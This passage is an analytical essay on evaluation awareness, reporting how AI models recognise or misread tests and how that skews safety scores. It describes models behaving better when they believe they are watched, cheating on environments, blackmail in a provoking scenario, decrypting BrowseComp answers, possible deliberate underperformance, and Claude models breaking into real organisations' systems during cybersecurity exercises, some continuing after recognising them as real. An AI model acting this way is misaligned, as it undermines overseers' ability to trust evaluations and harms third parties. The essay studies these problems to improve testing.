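*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that researchers had trained to put a marker in its output when it recognised a test. The model produced the marker more often when told in the prompt that the scenario was an evaluation, and almost never when told that it was not. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because the researchers had trained the link between recognition and behaviour into this model, the experiment is evidence that a prompt can change recognition, but not that other models have the link.

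### Recognising a test but mistaking its purpose

In these experiments, models behaved better when they took the situation for a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. The two OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable cases from real use. All six did the right thing less often in the test.

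Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Such a model has recognised the test but misclassified it, which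 is one of the four ways a situation can produce an error.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but this result is weaker than it looks, because if a model already recognises most of the tests, telling it so can change only the few runs in which it had not recognised the test.

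Other models show a similar pattern. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. A single measure of evaluation awareness combines these cases, although they affect behaviour in opposite ways.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Cheating may have fallen because the line hints that the test is about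 conduct, rather than because it announces a test. The work took a couple of days, the comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

### A test score as a forecast

Developers use safety tests to estimate how a model will behave after release. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses "safer than its predecessor" to mean that a model scored better on a set of evaluations. That score may not predict the model's behaviour in use if the model has evaluation awareness, because it may act differently when it believes it is being tested.

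Let a be the share of runs in which the model takes the situation for a test. If its rate of misbehaviour is m₁ in those runs and m₀ in the others, the overall rate is

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀.

The overall error rate is again a sum over situations, but the situations are now defined by whether the model believes it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed in 6.5% of cases when it said it was in a test and 55.1% when it said the situation was real. If those statements reflect what drove the behaviour, a model that recognises 70% of tests would have a measured rate of 21%. If it mistook only 10% of the same situations for tests in deployment, its rate there would be 50%, so the test would understate the rate for this scenario by more than half. Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke blackmail, so the 50% does not predict the rate in ordinary office use.

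A new model can also look safer than the old one without behaving any better, simply because it recognises the test more often. If the two rates stayed the same and *a* rose from 2% to 20.6%, as it did in the OpenAI training run, the measured rate would fall from 54% to 45%.

peralice's results suggest that this can happen in practice. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of environments that offered it opportunities to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On a programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, however, Fable 5.2 cheated as well. peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is confined to recognisable traps.

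Evaluators might correct a test score by giving more weight to runs in which the model did not recognise the test, much as engineers can reweight rainy images for a wetter climate. This requires a reliable sign of recognition in each run, and remarks in the model's reasoning are not reliable enough. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The direction of the correction is also uncertain, since OpenAI's six models did worse in the test than in use. On that test, the gaps differed by 27 points between models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

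A biased test may still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, among six models, those with better scores on this test also tended to do better in use. That makes the score useful for choosing between two models, though six is a small sample. It is much less useful for deciding whether either is safe enough to release, which depends on the actual rate of misbehaviour.

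Scores for ability have a similar weakness. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer found this way is weak evidence that the model searches well. A model could also score lower if it recognised a test of dangerous skills and deliberately underperformed.

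A more direct remedy is to make the test resemble use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI had new models continue real conversations and used their behaviour to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecast was closer than the earlier rate in 8 of 11 cases. It also did better than a test with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the two could be compared. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. A method no better than assuming the earlier rate would be closer in at least 8 of 11 cases 11% of the time by chance.

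Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, because another program has to make up the tools' outputs. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those outputs can reveal the simulation, and that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

### Real companies inside an exercise

Models also mistake real situations for tests. The six OpenAI models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in up to 23.5% of the real Codex cases. Tests are rare in everyday use, so nearly all such remarks there must be wrong. For example, if a model mentions a test in 70% of tests and 14% of real cases, and one case in 1,000 is a test, only 0.5% of those remarks are correct.

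In a cybersecurity exercise, a model that mistakes a real situation for a test can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found them by reviewing 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

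The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the machines connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. A company's realistic appearance was weak evidence that it was real, because such exercises often contain realistic details.

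Not all three models still took the situation for a simulation at the end. The table follows Anthropic's account, which is based on the reasoning the models wrote out.

| Model | Runs | What it took the targets to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | At first the intended target, later real systems | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real at first, then simulated | Continued |
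| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated for most of the run, later real | Stopped |

Anthropic concludes that the models mostly acted on a false belief about whether the environment was real. That fits Mythos 5 and the early part of the other runs, but not the end of the four Opus 4.7 runs. In two of those four, the model correctly recognised that the systems were real but wrongly concluded that it was allowed to attack them, reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later gives this reason for every run in which a model recognised a real system and carried on, but its detailed account mentions it for only two, so it is unclear why the model continued in the other two.

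Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 noted that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. The run took place in 2026, so real systems would have shown the same year, and the date was not evidence of a simulation. The model had probably seen little text from 2026 in training, which would make a correct date look staged. It never revisited its conclusion, and when outside systems began to install the software, it took them for part of the exercise. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

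A model that is nearly sure it is in a simulation should still allow for being wrong. If attacking a real organisation is 100 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds 1%. Anthropic also holds that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed. In its published guidelines, which cheema quotes, the company already advises Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real.

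The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own when it found that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning is justified, because a model that stops only half the time could easily stop in a single run.

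Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. The false prompt and the open connection are good reasons for that view of how each run began, but they are a weaker excuse for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued. Outsiders could not easily check the account when Anthropic published it. The company planned to release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week but withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

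### Making tests safe without making them obvious

Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have reached the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Ryan reports that the company has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests more like deployment. Containing models during tests conflicts with this aim, because a list of permitted targets and a sealed network both show the model that it is in an exercise.

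How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on the test's purpose. A hacking exercise measures skill, which a model can show even when it knows the target is fictional, provided that it tries. Setting clear limits therefore does little to weaken the exercise. A test of whether a model respects a warning when the consequences seem real loses much of its value once the model recognises the test. Such a test still needs a sealed environment, so its designers have to simulate the outside world well enough that the model finds no inconsistencies, and check the simulation again for each new model.
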